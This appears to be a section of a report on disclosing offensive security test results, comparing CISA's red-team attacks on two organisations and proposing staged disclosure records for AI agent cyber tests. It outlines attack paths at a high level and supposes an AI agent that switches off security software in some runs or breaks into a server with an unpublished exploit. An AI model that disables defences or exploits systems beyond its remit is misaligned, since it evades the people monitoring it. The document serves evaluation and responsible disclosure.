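*A Tale of Two SOCs*, CISA's August 2026 report on its two simulated attacks, shows how much a publisher can disclose about an attack while hiding where it happened. The table combines the accounts in Starks (2026); *Water sector passes, government sector fails*; The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026); and eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

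| Stage | Organisation A, government services | Organisation B, water utility |
|---|---|---|
| First access | Factory passwords on a web application let the testers send phishing emails from an internal address and take over four workstations | Three employees clicked malicious links |
| EDR alerts | Low and medium severity | Medium severity, one for each malicious program |
| First response | None that was effective | Staff isolated the three workstations within 20 minutes |
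| Continuing the test | The testers kept their access | The utility's own IT staff started the testers' program on a chosen computer |
| Control of the Windows network | A default setting and a misconfigured certificate template | The readable password of an account with excessive rights |
| Further access | Three sensitive business systems, cloud resources and the security team's email | Sensitive business systems, cloud resources and a gateway to the industrial network |
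| Later response | Staff dismissed a real alert as a false positive | Staff noticed activity on the gateway and isolated it |

The EDR software produced similar alerts at both organisations. Staff at the water utility isolated a computer in response to a medium-severity alert, while the government organisation received low- and medium-severity alerts and did not act effectively on any of them. A table showing only detection categories could therefore make the two defences look about equally good, because the difference appears in the response field.

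CISA wrote that its testers moved through Organisation A "undetected", and The Hacker News says the organisation detected none of the attack. The software did raise alerts, so both mean that the staff did not recognise the intrusion. A detection record avoids this ambiguity by listing the software's alerts and the staff's response separately.

CISA also had unusual evidence of how the security team responded. Its testers read the team's email and saw that alerts arrived but nobody acted on them. Readers can't check those emails, which would probably identify the organisation, but they know how CISA reached its conclusion.

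CISA could describe the methods in detail because, as eWeek reports, it identified no zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker). The testers relied on poor settings, readable passwords and excessive permissions, which other organisations can look for in their own networks. The sensitive information was the identity of two organisations that might still have had some of these weaknesses. An AI study on an invented company's network has no identity to protect, but its agent may have used an unpublished method.

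The assessed organisation also has a say in what CISA releases. CISA published a report on another simulated attack in coordination with the organisation it tested (CISA, 2024). According to the report, the testers first attack without notice, then work with the organisation's staff on the weaknesses they found. Starks notes that CISA published its first such report in 2023 and only a few since, so these reports cannot replace regular tests.

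### Reporting standards for AI tests

Current standards for reporting AI tests cover what the model can do in much more detail than what the defences detect. Researchers proposed one such standard, STREAM, in August 2025 for chemical and biological tests. Its items include an example question, the grading method, the steps taken to get the model's best performance, and a comparison with people. Cyber testers can adopt most of these items, but would have to add their own on the network's defences.

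NIST, the US standards agency, published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests in January 2026. It covers how to set up a test, run it and report the results with their uncertainty. The guidance would help readers interpret a success rate from 12 runs, but it does not specify a record of what the security products on an attacked network registered.

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to graded access. Companies that sign it must assess several risks, including the use of their models for cyberattacks, and send a report to the EU's AI Office. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples can be complete records of what an agent did. The public may receive only a summary, with sensitive details removed.

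Five random runs are useful for checking how an agent usually behaves, but can easily miss rare behaviour. If an agent switches off the security software in one run in ten, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of the five runs will include it. The AI Office would also need the defences' logs to see whether they detected the agent, but the code does not specifically ask for those logs.

### Permission from developers, range owners and vendors

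Researchers may need permission from up to three other parties. An AI developer that gives them an unreleased model, or one without safeguards, can set conditions on what they publish. The owner of a range may want details of its layout kept secret, such as the computer names that Balassone and colleagues left out. Security product makers can restrict publication through their licences, which researchers may accept without reading when they install the software.

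CrowdStrike's *Software Terms of Use* forbid users from running stress tests or competitive benchmarks on the software or publishing any performance data about it, though they leave some room to compare it with other products. A Palo Alto Networks licence distributed through Microsoft's marketplace bars customers from publishing benchmark, performance or comparison tests of its products, "in whole or in part". Replacing a product's name with a code might not avoid either restriction, because neither is limited to results that name the product.

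Lawyers call such terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database tests in the 1980s angered the software company Oracle. Vendors sometimes invoke them. In 2020 Palo Alto Networks sent a cease-and-desist letter to Orca Security, a smaller competitor that had posted videos comparing the two companies' products (Vumetric, *Palo Alto Networks threatens to sue security startup for comparison review*, 2020). A court might not enforce such a clause, and in 2003 a New York court stopped the maker of McAfee's antivirus software from using a similar one. But a university's lawyers may prefer to withhold a result rather than risk a lawsuit.

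A security vendor's contract may also restrict publishing the alerts themselves. CrowdStrike's *Terms and Conditions* define "CrowdStrike Data" to include the detections its products generate. The definition alone doesn't forbid publishing an alert, but researchers who want to print one should check the rest of their contract for restrictions on this data.

The simplest solution is to get the vendor's written permission, before the first run, to publish the product's name, results and screenshots. This is realistic, since CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are both taking part in PIVOT, whose results will be public. If a vendor insists on approving the results, the researchers should decline or tell readers about the condition. They can also use open-source monitoring tools, as the academic studies with AI defenders did, though the results would be less informative about the products that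 large companies buy.

### One record in three versions

Suppose an agent on the thirty-computer range breaks into the backup server on 1 February, using a previously unknown flaw in the backup program. The researchers tell the program's maker the same day and set a 90-day deadline, which ends on 2 May. They publish their study on 1 March. The maker releases a fix on 20 March, and the researchers wait another 30 days before they add the details.

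Some fields are the same in every version. The action lasted from 14:02 to 14:06, the technique was Exploitation of Remote Services, and the agent succeeded. The EDR product, whose vendor agreed to publication before the test, stored telemetry but raised no alert. The other fields differ as follows.

| Field | Public, 1 March | Public, 19 April | Restricted, from 1 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Number only: 23 | All except the exploit | All, including the exploit |
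| Target | A server | The backup server | The backup server, with its full configuration |
| Flawed program | Withheld; maker informed, deadline 2 May | Name, affected versions and fix | Name, affected versions and cause of the flaw |
| Evidence | Hash of the full record; statement by two outside reviewers | Log extract; screenshot with the exploit covered | Full logs and original screenshot |

On 1 March, readers can include the action in their totals and see that it raised no alert, but they have to rely on the reviewers for proof that the break-in happened. The target is listed only as "a server" because the published description of the range lists a single backup program, so anyone who knew that the agent had attacked the backup server could guess which program to examine.

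Each reader of the restricted version should get only the parts they need. The program's maker needs the exploit to repair the flaw, but not the EDR product's results. The EDR vendor can write a detection from the telemetry and the commands that followed the break-in, so it doesn't need the exploit. The two reviewers need the full logs but can read them on the researchers' computer. A government body that warns other organisations may need only the program's name and a way to limit access to it.

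The fix on 20 March reveals some of the withheld details early, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find what the maker changed. They may have a working exploit before 19 April. The extra 30 days therefore mainly help customers who install the fix quickly. If the maker had missed the 2 May deadline, the researchers could have named the program and told customers how to disconnect it from the rest of the network, while still withholding the exploit.

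The EDR vendor might also write a new detection before 19 April. The researchers could then repeat the break-in on a clean copy of the range and add the new result with its date. They should leave the original entry as Telemetry, because that is all a customer would have had on 1 February.
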